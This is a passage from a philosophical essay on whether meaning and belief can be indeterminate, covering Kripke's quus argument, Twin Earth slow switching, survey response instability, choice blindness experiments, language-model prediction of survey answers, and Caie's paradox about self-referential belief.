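In 1982 the philosopher Saul Kripke published an argument, drawn from his reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein, that doesn't need this premise. Suppose Mara has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she says 125. A sceptic tells her that if she wants to use "plus" as she always has, she should say 5. He agrees that 68 and 57 add up to 125, but he suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", a rule that gives the sum when both numbers are smaller than 57 and gives 5 in every other case. All her past answers fit both addition and quus.

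Kripke agrees that the suggestion is wild and no doubt false. But if so, some fact about Mara must make it false, and he asks what that fact is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* stresses that the sceptic isn't questioning her memory or her arithmetic. She may recall her whole past perfectly, and cite private thoughts and feelings as well as behaviour. The fact she cites must also show why 125 is the answer she *ought* to give, not just the one she will give.

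If Mara says that she once gave herself a general instruction, such as "count the two heaps together", the sceptic can ask what she meant by "count", since she has only ever counted heaps of a limited size. A mental picture has the same problem, because she could apply it in more than one way.

A better answer is that she was always disposed to say 125 if anyone asked. Kripke makes three objections. Her dispositions are finite, because some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, but addition applies to all numbers. She is also disposed to make mistakes, such as forgetting to carry a digit, which are not part of what she means by "plus". And a disposition concerns what she would say, not what she should say.

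Even if the first objection is right, Mara's dispositions count against this version of quus if she would have said 125. The sceptic then has to choose a rule that departs from addition only at numbers too large for anyone to handle. Someone who accepts the dispositional answer could say that she definitely didn't mean quus, but leave open whether she meant addition or this other rule. That would be a much smaller indeterminacy than the one Kripke describes. But they would still need a way to separate her mistakes from what she meant, and it is hard to find one that doesn't already assume which rule she was following.

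Another option is to say that Mara means addition, and that this is a basic fact about her which nothing simpler explains. Kripke found such a fact mysterious. The view gives the question a determinate answer, but it gives the sceptic no independent reason to believe that the fact exists.

Kripke attributes to Wittgenstein a solution that does without such a fact. Other people are entitled to say that Mara means addition if her answers agree with theirs in enough cases. This explains why it is reasonable to say that she means addition and unreasonable to say that she means quus, but it doesn't provide a determinate answer about what she means.

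### Whether we simply know what we mean

Many people will think that Mara can settle both disputes by reflecting, since she surely knows that she means rabbits and addition. John Searle made this objection to Quine in 1987, in *Indeterminacy, Empiricism, and the First Person* (Searle, 2010, in a reprint). He says that Quine's account leaves no conscious thoughts or inner meanings between the stimulus and the spoken response. If that were right, Searle argues, there would be no difference for him between meaning a rabbit and meaning a brief stage in a rabbit's life. He knows from his own case that there is a difference, so he concludes that Quine's behaviourism is false. Simon Blackburn similarly says that he knows what he means when he says that rabbits are good to eat.

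Hossein Khani replies that Quine can't easily drop his behaviourism, because it comes from his view that every fact depends on the physical facts. This shows that giving up behaviourism would be hard for Quine, but not that Searle is wrong. Facts about Mara's brain are physical too, so someone could accept that they are relevant to meaning without believing in anything non-physical.

A better objection to Searle is that his reply assumes that Quine's conclusion is false. Mara certainly distinguishes "rabbit" from "rabbit part", because she doesn't use the two expressions interchangeably. But Quine can accept this, since his rival translations preserve every such difference. To refute him, Mara must know that "rabbit" picks out whole rabbits and nothing else, and Quine disputes that there is any such fact for her to know. It can still be reasonable to accept Searle's reply, because anyone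 who is surer of meaning rabbits than of behaviourism has good grounds for rejecting behaviourism. But the reply is much less useful against Kripke, whose sceptic lets Mara cite any conscious experience she likes and asks how it could fix what she means.

Donald Davidson agreed with Quine that reference is indeterminate, but denied that this threatens our knowledge of our own minds. In essays collected in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (Davidson, 2001), he asks why we presume that a speaker is right about what she believes. Suppose Mara sincerely says "Wagner died happy", and she and her listener both know that she holds this sentence true. If she also knows what the sentence means, she knows what she believes. Her listener may not know, because he has to work out what she means from evidence like her other remarks and her background.

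Davidson thinks that Mara can't be in the same position with her own words. If she and a stranger share no language and must learn to communicate, the best she can do is apply her sounds consistently to things they can both see. He can't interpret her unless she does. When she does, her words generally mean what she intends, and there is no wider community whose usage she could be getting wrong. So we must presume that a speaker usually knows what she means, although she can be mistaken.

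Davidson also explains how Mara can have this authority even when reference isn't settled. Suppose we interpret her word "Rome" as standing for an area 100 miles south of Rome, and "is a city in Italy" as applying to areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. "Rome is a city in Italy" is then true in exactly the same circumstances as before. If we reinterpret the rest of her vocabulary to match, every sentence keeps its truth conditions. Davidson compares the two interpretations to weighing a parcel in pounds and in kilograms, which gives different numbers for the same weight. On this view, neither interpretation is the right one, so Mara isn't missing anything when she can't pick between them. In Parfit's terms, "Is her belief about Rome or the area to the south?" would be an empty question.

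This answers the charge that indeterminacy would leave us ignorant of our own thoughts. The comparison with weight is less convincing as an account of reference. Mara may have learned the word "Rome" by visiting the city, which seems to connect her with Rome rather than the countryside to the south. Davidson could reinterpret the word "visiting" too, so that her sentence about the visit fits both schemes. But reinterpreting the sentence doesn't change where she went. If where she went helps to determine what she means, one interpretation is better than the other.

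Davidson's account doesn't answer Kripke either. The two interpretations of "Rome" agree about when each sentence is true, whereas plus and quus give different answers to 68 + 57, so they can't be two ways of recording the same fact. Davidson shows why, if someone can interpret Mara, we must presume that she knows what she means. But an interpreter who hears only her past sums has the same finite list of examples as she does. Davidson assumes that she means something by "plus", which Kripke's sceptic denies.

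Davidson gives a more everyday example in which the choice of interpretation does affect whether a belief is true. He consistently calls certain things green that most people call blue. He may have false beliefs about their colour, or he may use the two words slightly differently and have true beliefs. He thinks there may be no way to choose, since an interpreter can make either account work by adjusting the rest of what she attributes to him. On both accounts he knows that he believes the things he calls green to be green, but it remains unsettled whether that belief conflicts with what other people believe.

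### Words that divide between two things

Reference can also be unsettled in a more limited way that doesn't depend on any general doubt about meaning. In Hartry Field's example, nothing decided whether people before Newton meant mass or weight when they called one thing "heavier than" another. In *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, Field concludes that the term "sort of stood for" both relations, though an object with both more mass and more weight than another was still definitely heavier in their sense. He rejects the view that the term stood for some third relation, because no third relation fits their usage better. He also rejects the view that it stood for nothing, because then nobody before Newton ever said anything true in calling a cannonball heavier than an apple.

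The same thing later happened to "mass". After Einstein, physicists could distinguish an object's rest mass, which doesn't depend on its speed, from its momentum per unit of velocity, which increases with speed. An electron that moves fast enough has less rest mass than a stationary proton but more momentum per unit of velocity. If a follower of Newton had believed that the proton was more massive, it would have been unsettled whether he was right. He couldn't have discovered this by examining his thoughts, because he lacked the concepts needed to state the two possibilities. Some words in today's theories may turn out to be ambiguous in the same way.

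Many people find it harder to accept that their own words are indeterminate than that someone else's are. "By 'rabbit' I mean rabbits" sounds undeniable, but it doesn't determine exactly which things the word picks out. Field explains why with an example from the philosopher Robert Brandom. Mathematicians call one square root of −1 "*i*" and the other "−*i*". The two behave so similarly that if we swapped them in every mathematical sentence, every truth would remain true. Field concludes that nothing determines which of the two "*i*" refers to. Yet "'*i*' refers to *i*" is definitely true, because whichever number we assign to "*i*", we must also interpret "refers" so that it links "*i*" with that number.

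So Mara can say "By 'rabbit' I mean rabbits" and be certainly right, even if Quine is also right. This doesn't show that "rabbit" is indeterminate, because rabbits and rabbit parts are not interchangeable the way the two square roots are. But it does mean that Searle and Blackburn need more than the truth of such sentences to refute Quine.

### Moving between two kinds of water

The reference of a word can also change without the person using it noticing. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that seems just like ours but has a different liquid in its lakes and taps. The liquid looks and tastes like water, and the inhabitants call it "water". Putnam argued that a woman on Earth and her exact double on Twin Earth mean different things by "water", because they learned the word from different liquids. Searle disagrees because he thinks meanings are in the head.

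If Putnam is right, moving someone could gradually change what she believes. Suppose somebody takes Mara to Twin Earth while she is asleep, and she never finds out. The next morning she says, "There's water in this glass." Her word still refers to the liquid she grew up with, so she is mistaken. But after she has spent twenty years drinking, washing in and talking about twater, her word seems to refer to twater, which would make the same remark true. Philosophers call this gradual change slow switching.

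In 1989 the philosopher Paul Boghossian used slow switching to argue that, if Putnam is right, we don't know our own thoughts simply by reflecting on them. Suppose Mara learns about the two liquids, and learns that she has moved between the planets at some time in her life. She can't tell by reflecting whether she was thinking about water or twater on a particular day years ago. But she may have forgotten nothing about that day. If she knew then what she was thinking, and has forgotten nothing, she should know now. Boghossian concludes that she didn't know at the time.

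Tyler Burge, who also holds that our surroundings help to determine what we think, has a two-part answer. When Mara thinks "I am thinking that water is wet", she thinks the thought that she attributes to herself. Both thoughts are about the same liquid, so she can't attribute the wrong thought to herself, even if she can't tell water from twater. Burge holds that memory can work similarly, by preserving the content of an earlier thought, much as "it" can refer to whatever an earlier speaker mentioned. When Mara remembers thinking that water was wet, she is again thinking about the liquid she was thinking about then.

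Burge's answer undermines Boghossian's argument, because Mara's failure to choose between two descriptions of her thought doesn't show that she has lost the thought. But his answer leaves her with less self-knowledge than most people think they have. She might reason, "I swam in water as a child, and there is water in this glass, so I swam in the same kind of liquid as this." If her memory preserves the old meaning while her remark about the glass has the new one, she has made a logical mistake that careful thought would not reveal. Boghossian later based a further objection on this kind of mistake.

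So far, each of Mara's thoughts has been about one liquid or the other, even if she can't say which. Midway through the change, that may not be true. Davidson has a similar example in which lightning destroys him and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into his exact replica. He holds that the replica at first means nothing by "house", since it didn't learn the word from houses or from people talking about them, and that it needs time to acquire the right history. He doesn't say how much time. It is hard to believe that there is an exact number of hours, or that Mara's word changes its reference on a particular day, though an epistemicist would say that it does.

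Mara's word "water" may sort of refer to both liquids for a while, as "heavier than" sort of stood for both mass and weight. If we treat the two liquids as two precisifications of her word, we get the following results while she is on Twin Earth.

| What Mara believes | If "water" refers to water | If "water" refers to twater | Is her belief true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water is a liquid. | true | true | definitely yes |
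| There is water in this glass. | false | true | no determinate answer |
| I swam in water as a child. | true | false | no determinate answer |
| I swam in water as a child, and there is water in this glass. | false | false | definitely no |

Neither part of the last belief is definitely false, but the whole belief is, because one part is wrong whichever liquid her word refers to.

Burge thinks instead that someone in Mara's position can acquire a new concept of twater without losing her old concept of water, and that context can determine which one she is using. Her belief about her childhood could then be definitely about water and her belief about the glass definitely about twater, so that both are true. This removes the indeterminacy once she has both concepts, but while she is still acquiring the second, it may be unsettled whether her thought about the glass is about twater yet.

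Throughout the change, Mara can truthfully say, "I believe that there is water in this glass." If the reference of "water" is unsettled, it is unsettled in the same way in her belief and in her report, so her report is correct whichever liquid we take the word to refer to. She definitely believes that there is water in the glass, but if someone who knows about both planets asks which liquid she believes is in it, there may be no answer.

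## When being asked shapes the answer

In *An Epistemological Nightmare* (1982), the logician Raymond Smullyan told a story about a man who apparently can't always report his own beliefs correctly. Most people assume that they can, as Mara did when she said that she believed there was water in her glass.

### The machine that contradicted Frank

Frank has recovered from an eye disease that made him see colours wrongly. He visits an "experimental epistemologist", who studies what people believe by scanning their brains. The epistemologist holds up a red book and asks what colour it is. Frank has become cautious, so he says only that it seems red to him. The epistemologist tells him that the brain scan shows this is false. Frank tries "I believe that this book is red", and then "I believe that I believe that the book is red". The scan shows that both statements are false, as is every longer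 statement he could build in the same way.

Frank assumes that nobody can be mistaken about his own beliefs. The epistemologist assumes that beliefs are physical states of the brain, which an instrument can detect whatever the person says. Frank suggests that they may mean different things by "belief". The epistemologist scans both their brains and announces that they mean the same thing by it, but this won't persuade anyone who doubts that the machine can detect meanings.

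Both assumptions seem too strong. The machine's builders must have checked its early readings against what people sincerely said and did, because they had nothing else to use. But people can come to trust an instrument over the kind of report they once used to test it. They first judged thermometers by what felt hot or cold, and they now trust a thermometer over a feverish man who says he is freezing. So a well-tested machine might show that Frank is wrong on one occasion, but it could hardly show that most people are wrong about most of their beliefs.

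Frank has made many false statements about his beliefs without having any false beliefs. He thinks the machine's readings lead to an absurdity, because if all his statements are false, he must have infinitely many false beliefs about himself. But to be mistaken in thinking that he believes the book is red, he would have to believe that he believes it, and according to the readings he doesn't. The same is true at every level, because whenever one of his statements is false, he doesn't believe the one before it. He later argues that, since he doesn't believe the book is red, he must believe that it isn't. But a person can have no belief either way, as the epistemologist has none about whether there is life on Jupiter.

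The readings are consistent but could still be wrong, and it is odd that an honest man would assert so many things he doesn't believe. A doctor in the story explains that Frank's eye disease left him unable to trust his eyes completely, and that his doubts then spread to his own mind. This explanation is plausible, but it also suggests that Frank may have an in-between belief about the book, which a machine that only sorts statements into true and false would misclassify.

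The epistemologist is in a worse position than Frank because he uses the machine to find out what he himself believes. When he asks himself, he never gets an answer. One day the machine advises him to stop trusting it. If the machine is reliable, he should follow this advice, but once he distrusts the machine, he has no reason to follow it. He turns to logic and constructs one proof that he should trust the machine and another that he shouldn't. Anyone else could pick the more convincing proof, but he can find out which one convinces him only by consulting the machine, which would mean already trusting it.

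The doctor sees no contradiction in the advice, because a reliable machine could correctly indicate that a particular man would be better off without it. There may also be a fact about whether the epistemologist trusts the machine. He consults it about everything, which is good evidence that he does. But the doctor says the man's brain and the machine were influencing each other. If each reading changes the state it describes, it may be out of date by the time he sees it. He escapes only when a few parts burn out and the machine begins to contradict itself, which makes him distrust it completely.

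### Looking at the world to learn what one believes

The doctor says that if he asked someone the colour of the book and heard "I believe it is red", he would doubt that the person believed it, because someone who did would say "It is red". Gareth Evans made a related point in 1982. If someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you consider facts about armies and treaties rather than your own mind, just as you would if they asked whether there will be one. Philosophers call this transparency, because you look through the question about your belief to a question about the world.

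The epistemologist asks himself what he believes about the machine and waits for an answer to appear. He never checks the machine's record to judge whether it is reliable. If he did, and concluded that it was, he would then trust it, and he could say so without a scan.

The philosopher Alex Byrne defends this method, which can look like a mistake because the fact that a book is red is no evidence that Frank believes it is. He states it as a rule: if *p*, believe that you believe that *p*. A person can follow this rule only if she takes *p* to be true, which is the same as believing it, so her conclusion about herself will be right even if *p* is false. For example, a woman who thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia will correctly conclude that she believes it is.

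But the rule only guarantees that Priya has the belief when she applies it. Suppose a pollster asks her whether she believes her city should charge drivers to enter the centre. If she made up her mind last year, she will probably remember her conclusion when she thinks about traffic. If she has never considered the matter, she may think of slow buses, then of nurses who drive to night shifts, and decide in favour. Either way, "Yes, I believe it should" is true when she says it. But if she has only just decided, she had no such belief when the pollster began to speak. She can't use the rule to find out which of these happened, because thinking about buses gives her no evidence of what she believed yesterday.

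In 2005 the philosophers Nishi Shah and David Velleman proposed a more careful version. On this version, Priya should ask herself about the charge and notice her first response before she starts to reason. This makes her less likely to form a new belief while answering. However, her first response might come from the pollster's wording, or from annoyance at the bus that has just made her late.

Richard Moran thinks Priya can answer by making up her mind, and that it is a mistake to treat her answer as a report on something she has found there. In answering, she commits herself to the view that the city should charge drivers, and accepts that others may ask for her reasons. On his view, we defer to her about what she believes because it is up to her what to conclude. Moran contrasts this with a woman in psychoanalysis who accepts, on the evidence of her own behaviour, that she feels betrayed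 by someone, but finds no reason to think so when she asks herself whether that person betrayed her. She knows her own attitude only in the way she might know another person's.

Moran's view explains why it would be strange for Priya to say, "I probably believe in the charge, judging by how I have voted," but it doesn't imply that there was no answer before the pollster asked. The answer was yes if Priya had committed herself last year, and no if she had never thought about the charge and had no leanings, because she didn't yet believe in it. So a question can create a belief even when it already had a determinate answer. It is less clear whether there was an answer if Priya already had strong leanings both ways. And even if she commits herself today, her other tendencies may not follow, and she might still vote against the charge next week.

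### People who change their answers

Political scientists have long tried to find out how many people make up their answers on the spot. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), Converse argued that a great many do. He used a study in which interviewers asked the same Americans the same policy questions about every two years. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if they had all flipped coins. Converse estimated from voting records that about 18 in 20 members of Congress would have stayed on the same side.

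People's first answers predicted their third answers, four years later, as well as their second answers did. If people had been changing their minds, answers four years apart should have agreed less often than answers two years apart, because there was more time to change. Converse proposed a "black and white" model in which some people have fixed opinions and everyone else answers at random. It fitted almost perfectly for a question about whether government or private business should handle things like housing and electric power, and he estimated that fewer than 20% of the electorate had real opinions on that question. The model fitted other questions less well, and Converse supposed that a small group of people had really changed their minds about those. He concluded that large parts of the public have no meaningful beliefs even on long-standing political controversies, and researchers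 came to call their answers "non-attitudes".

Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, blamed the questions instead. His model allowed for vague questions and answer categories, and when he applied it to the earlier data, vagueness accounted for nearly all the inconsistency. For example, a voter might always have thought that the government should run power stations but not build houses. If an interviewer asks her about "things like electric power and housing", she may lean towards yes one year and towards no two years later. Her beliefs are definite and stable, but it is unclear whether they count as a yes to that question.

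Repeating a question can rule out some explanations but not others. Suppose the question allows only yes or no, opinion is evenly divided, and 65% of people give the same answer in any two successive interviews. Here is what three explanations would predict.

| Explanation | Same answer in interviews 1 and 2 | Same answer in interviews 1 and 3 | Same answer in all of the first three | Same answer in all of the first four |
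|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% have fixed opinions and 70% flip coins | 65% | 65% | 47.5% | 38.8% |
| Everyone has a fixed opinion but misreports it 22.6% of the time | 65% | 65% | 47.5% | 36.1% |
| Everyone has a 35% chance of changing sides between interviews | 65% | 54.5% | 42.3% | 27.5% |

Genuine changes of mind show up by the third interview, but coin-flipping and misreporting give identical results until the fourth, when the figures still differ by less than three percentage points. Researchers also could not identify the people who have opinions by looking for those who never change their answers. If 70% of people were flipping coins, more than a third of those who gave the same answer three times would have done so by luck.

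Converse also found that people who had brought up an issue without prompting elsewhere in their interviews gave much more stable answers about it. This suggests that vague wording can't fully explain the inconsistency, since everyone heard the same wording. A defender of Achen could say that people who often think about an issue settle on one way of reading the question. That may be right, but then the inconsistency comes partly from the respondents.

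*A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) argues that most people have considerations on both sides of most issues rather than a single fixed opinion. A question brings some of these to mind, especially ones they have thought about recently, and people answer by averaging whatever comes up. This explains why earlier questions can have such large effects. In a Cold War experiment, 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the United States, but 73% were willing when interviewers first asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia.

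Zaller and Feldman tested their theory on a survey of 457 people in May 1987 and 360 in June. Some respondents answered each question and then described what had gone through their minds, while others talked about the issue before answering. Across three issues, 36% to 48% of those who answered first showed some ambivalence, compared with about 75% of those who talked first. One teacher wanted more government spending in May because of a crisis in education, but a month later didn't mention schools and wanted cuts because government was too big.

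The teacher's case is a better candidate for indeterminacy than Converse's coin-flippers. Someone who has never thought about housing policy and says yes at random definitely had no such belief beforehand. The teacher could sincerely argue either side, depending on what came to mind, so it is much less clear whether the teacher believed in April that spending should rise. One could still insist that the teacher had two sets of reasons and no overall belief until someone asked.

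Zaller and Feldman's evidence that the considerations cause the answers has a weakness. Remarks people made after answering correlated with their answers at about 0.7, but remarks made beforehand correlated at only about 0.4. They think much of this gap comes from errors in recording the answers, but people may also choose reasons to fit an answer they have just given.

Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, asked people the same question twice within one survey, which left them hardly any time to change their minds. Similar questions came in between, and respondents usually chose between two imaginary political candidates. People seem not to notice the repetition. In an earlier study with the same design, none of 9,472 people mentioned it. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% changed their answer, when coin-flipping would give 50%. The figure was similar in a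 1948 American study in which people were asked a month apart how they would vote, though Jenke and King could only place it between 11% and 33%.

Jenke and King also tested the older explanations. Improving the wording of four questions made no significant difference to how often people changed their answers. Reminding people of the same considerations before they answered each time didn't help either, which counts against Zaller and Feldman's explanation. Jenke and King conclude that much of the inconsistency comes from randomness in human decisions. In eight experiments, they told people only the chance that one candidate was better for them, such as three in four. It makes sense to choose that candidate every time, but about half the respondents sometimes chose the other one.

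These experiments are good evidence that people can give different answers without changing their minds or misunderstanding the question. They are weaker evidence about whether people had beliefs beforehand, because nobody could have had an opinion about candidates who had just been invented. Almost nobody changed their answer about their gender, but 53% changed their answer to a long question about where they stood on environmental regulation, on a seven-point scale. A scale with more options gives people more ways to be inconsistent, but Jenke and King also blame the complicated wording, which partly supports Achen. Haste also made answers less consistent. People who spent about two seconds on a question were no more consistent than if they had flipped coins, while for those who took ten seconds or more, the rate of inconsistent answers levelled off at 22%.

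### Defending answers one did not give

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, secretly reversed some of people's answers to a moral survey. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. About half rated general principles, and the rest rated current issues. Some of the statements were on a slip of paper lightly glued to the first page. When participants folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed the opposite statements underneath, next to the original ratings. Someone who had strongly agreed that governments should not be allowed to monitor e-mail on a large scale now seemed to have strongly agreed that they should. The experimenters then asked participants to explain three of their ratings, two of which the trick had reversed.

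Participants noticed slightly less than half of the reversals, even counting cases where they said only afterwards that something had felt wrong. In all, 69% accepted at least one reversed answer, and people often argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said. Psychologists call this choice blindness. It also occurred on issues that people cared about. When people missed a reversal, their original rating was on average more than two points from the neutral midpoint, and they missed 31.4% of the reversals even when that rating was 1 or 9. Those who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing.

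Experiments on political views gave similar results. *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) reports that voters in an experiment during a Swedish election campaign detected no more than 22% of the altered replies. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) describes an online version run before Argentina's 2015 presidential election, in which participants left 55% of 4,848 altered answers uncorrected.

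These people may have had beliefs to begin with. A person may trust a written record over her memory, assume that she had good reasons for the recorded answer, and try to reconstruct them, and she could do this as easily with a real belief as without one. *Depolarizing American voters*, which reports experiments with US voters, suggests something like this happens when people look at what they seem to have answered and infer why they answered that way.

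The Argentine study offers some evidence that the original opinions survived. Participants were less confident about altered answers than about unaltered ones, even when they didn't ask to change them. Rieznik and colleagues call this unconscious detection. But the website always moved altered answers to just past the midpoint, so participants may have been less confident partly because the new answers looked lukewarm. The experimenters also told people that their answers put them closer to the candidate they opposed. Such feedback had changed some people's voting intentions in Sweden. In Argentina, 5% of the online participants who saw altered answers changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% of those who saw only their own answers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a smaller face-to-face version with 56 people, nobody switched candidates. So people can easily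 be misled about their views on particular policies without changing their choice of candidate.

People sometimes adopt a false answer after being led to believe they gave it. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) had 140 people mark their agreement with 12 political statements on a tablet. The software then moved two of their marks to the opposite side of the scale. The experimenters asked all the participants to confirm their answers and half of them to explain the answers as well. Participants corrected about half the altered answers. When they rated the statements again later in the session, and once more about a week later, their opinions had shifted toward the false answers. The shift was considerably larger among those who had given reasons, and a second experiment with 232 people had the same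 results.

This is the clearest evidence that questioning people can change what they believe, because the experimenters knew what each person had said beforehand and chose the direction of the change. It also partly fits Moran's view, since people who gave reasons for an opinion came closer to holding it. But Moran describes someone who decides what to think by considering the issue, while these people started from a false record of their opinion and looked for reasons to support it.

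The experiment also makes it harder to treat stable answers as evidence of existing beliefs. Suppose Priya has never thought about charging drivers, makes up an answer for the pollster, and defends it. If she gives the same answer a week later, the first interview could have created that belief, but a researcher might conclude that she had held it all along.

### Predicting an answer before anyone asks

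One way around this problem is to check whether someone could have predicted Priya's answer before the first interview. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, tried this with 1,052 American adults. An AI system interviewed each of them for about two hours about their lives and views. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and answered the same questions again two weeks later. The researchers gave a language model information about one participant, withheld that person's answer to a question, and told the model to answer as that person would.

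*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) reports that in the original study, the model's answers were 85% as accurate as the participants' own attempts to repeat their answers. Park and colleagues have since redone the study with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and got about 92%. Here is how often each method matched people's first answers to 150 survey questions.

| Method | Answers matched |
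|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 35% |
| Giving everyone the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Claude, knowing only facts such as age, race and party | 60.4% |
| Claude, with the interview | 69.4% |
| Claude, with the interview and answers to other survey questions | 72.8% |
| A smaller model with the same information, also trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The participants themselves, two weeks later | 79.5% |

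Much of this accuracy comes from questions that most people answer alike. Giving everyone the most common answer matches 59.3%, and the best result with Claude closes about two thirds of the gap between that and the participants' own consistency. Knowing someone's attitudes also didn't help predict their choices in games played for real money, where no version of Claude did better than the average choice.

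Ahn and colleagues use a stricter test. They subtract the average answer to each question and test whether a language model can predict how far a particular person will depart from it. In one dataset, 2,058 people answered some of the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. About 61% of the variation in these departures was stable, and 39% was noise. Most of the variation between people on these questions was therefore not random, although some of the stability could come from beliefs that people formed when they first answered. Most of the stable part was specific to particular questions, just as someone may like jazz more than most people do but dislike coriander. The language model recovered about a tenth of this part, while people's own earlier answers recovered 58%. Newer models and richer descriptions still left most of it unexplained.

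The model did better on politics, recovering about a quarter of the question-specific part on ten questions about government policies, compared with less than 1% on 29 others. This may be one reason Park and colleagues' results look more impressive, since their survey is largely about social and political attitudes. They also used a newer model and gave it a long interview with each person.

A predictor can match a person's answers more often than those answers match each other, so the person's own consistency isn't a strict limit on the predictor's score. Suppose Priya's considerations are mixed, so that she would say yes to the charge 80% of the time. The chance that two of her answers match is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, but a predictor that always guesses yes will be right 80% of the time. Even if a predictor matched her answers as often as they match each other, that wouldn't show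 that she has a settled belief.

Predictors also tend to fail where people are inconsistent. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) compares people's consistency with a language model's accuracy on 68 questions. On average, people repeated their answers 82% of the time, and the model was right 76% of the time. The model usually did worse on questions that people answered less consistently (rank correlation 0.64). The paper attributes this to ambiguous questions, as Achen might have. But Converse would expect the same pattern, because nobody can predict random answers.

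Nobody has yet found a general way to tell a person who has no belief from one who has a belief and reports it badly. It is easier to recognise a belief that has changed, as long as researchers ask at least three times or change the answers themselves. Successfully predicting an answer provides evidence that repeated answers can't, because the prediction can use information from before the question was asked. In the study by Park and colleagues, interviewees directly stated their answers to about one in ten of the survey questions, so they had plainly taken a view on those before the survey began. For about another four in ten, the interviews only gave a basis for inferring the answer.

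Suppose Priya tells an interviewer that her bus is always stuck behind cars and that she worries about her son's asthma. A model predicts that she will support a congestion charge, and when a pollster asks, she does. She was already inclined to give that answer before the pollster asked. But if she had never considered the charge, that inclination may not have amounted to a belief. Moran would say that she hadn't yet made up her mind. Schwitzgebel could say that she had a few of the tendencies that go with the belief but lacked others, such as feeling sure of it or bringing it up with friends. The model could predict her answer equally well whether or not she already had the belief.

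## Questions about belief that refer to themselves

The belief Priya formed when the pollster questioned her had no effect on whether the city should charge drivers. But some claims are about whether a person believes those very claims, and believing such a claim can make it false. Suppose Iris writes down the sentence "I do not believe that B is true", labels it B, and is then asked whether she believes that B is true. B is false if she does and true if she doesn't.

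### Why both answers look irrational

Caie (2011), in *Paradox and Belief*, uses a sentence like this to argue that three plausible principles about rational belief can't all be true. The consistency principle is that a rational person doesn't believe both a claim and its negation. The evidence principle is that if someone's evidence makes a claim certain, rationality requires her to believe it. The possibility principle is that someone who has been rational so far can always remain rational.

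The argument also assumes two things about Iris. First, she knows that B is true exactly if she doesn't believe it, which follows from the wording of B. Second, she always knows whether she believes B. If she does, she believes that she does, and if she doesn't, she believes that she doesn't. She is never wrong about this.

Suppose Iris doesn't believe B. She knows that she doesn't, and she knows that B is true if she doesn't believe it. Her evidence makes B certain, so she violates the evidence principle, which requires her to believe B.

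Suppose instead that she does believe B. She knows that she believes it and that this makes B false. The evidence principle now requires her to believe that B is not true, and the consistency principle then requires her not to believe that it is true. Since she does believe B, she again violates at least one of the principles.

Iris either believes B or doesn't, so she is irrational whatever she does, even though she made no earlier mistake. This contradicts the possibility principle. The last step relies on classical logic both for the assumption that she either believes B or doesn't and for reasoning by cases, which means drawing a conclusion because it follows from each alternative.

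### Responses that keep classical logic

One way out is to say that B expresses no claim because it refers to itself. Caie answers with the example of a blackboard in room 301. The only sentence on it is, in effect, "What the sentence on the blackboard in room 301 expresses is not true." John thinks the sentence there is "2 + 2 = 5", so he believes that what the sentence on the blackboard in room 301 expresses is not true. The words on the blackboard must therefore express something that a person can believe. Iris used a label where the blackboard has a description, but she could replace "B" with "the sentence on my notepad". Another difficulty is that if B expresses nothing, it isn't true. Iris can see this, so she doesn't believe that B is true, which seems to be just what B states.

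The philosopher Earl Conee rejected the evidence principle for cases like this, in which believing a claim would destroy the evidence for it. Iris could then rationally decline to believe B. But Caie has another version of the puzzle that doesn't use the evidence principle. Let Q be the claim that Iris doesn't believe Q. If she doesn't believe Q, she knows that she doesn't, so she believes that she doesn't. But this means she believes Q, which is a contradiction. If she does believe Q, she also believes that she believes it. That is the negation of Q, so her beliefs are inconsistent.

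One could object that this version just describes a mind built to be inconsistent. If a man's brain made him believe the negation of everything he believed, that wouldn't cast doubt on the rule against contradictory beliefs. The objection is fair if Iris's self-knowledge is just a fact about her brain, but it is weaker if rationality itself requires people to notice what they plainly believe.

Caie accepts that real people often don't know what they believe, but his argument needs only one possible thinker who knows whether she believes one sentence. To block it, an objector would have to say that such self-knowledge is impossible or irrational, and it would be odd if Iris had to be ignorant of her own mind to be rational. Saying that she can only be nearly certain doesn't help much. If strong evidence can require belief without certainty, then being nearly certain that she doesn't believe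 B is enough to require her to believe B.

The remaining option is to give up the possibility principle and accept that no attitude Iris could take is rational. Caie objects that criticising someone's beliefs implies that she could have had others that were not open to criticism. This is a good reason not to blame Iris. It is less clearly a reason to think that nothing is wrong with her attitude, since a belief she can see to be false looks defective even if she had no better alternative.

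### Leaving it unsettled whether she believes it

On most of these responses, there is still a yes-or-no answer to whether Iris believes B. Caie instead proposes that it is indeterminate whether she does. His argument starts from the liar paradox, which concerns the sentence "This sentence is not true". If the sentence is true, it isn't, and if it isn't true, it is. Some philosophers respond by giving up part of classical logic. Some of them do not accept that the liar sentence is either true or not true. Supervaluationists accept this but reject reasoning by cases. A few philosophers hold that the sentence is both true and not true.

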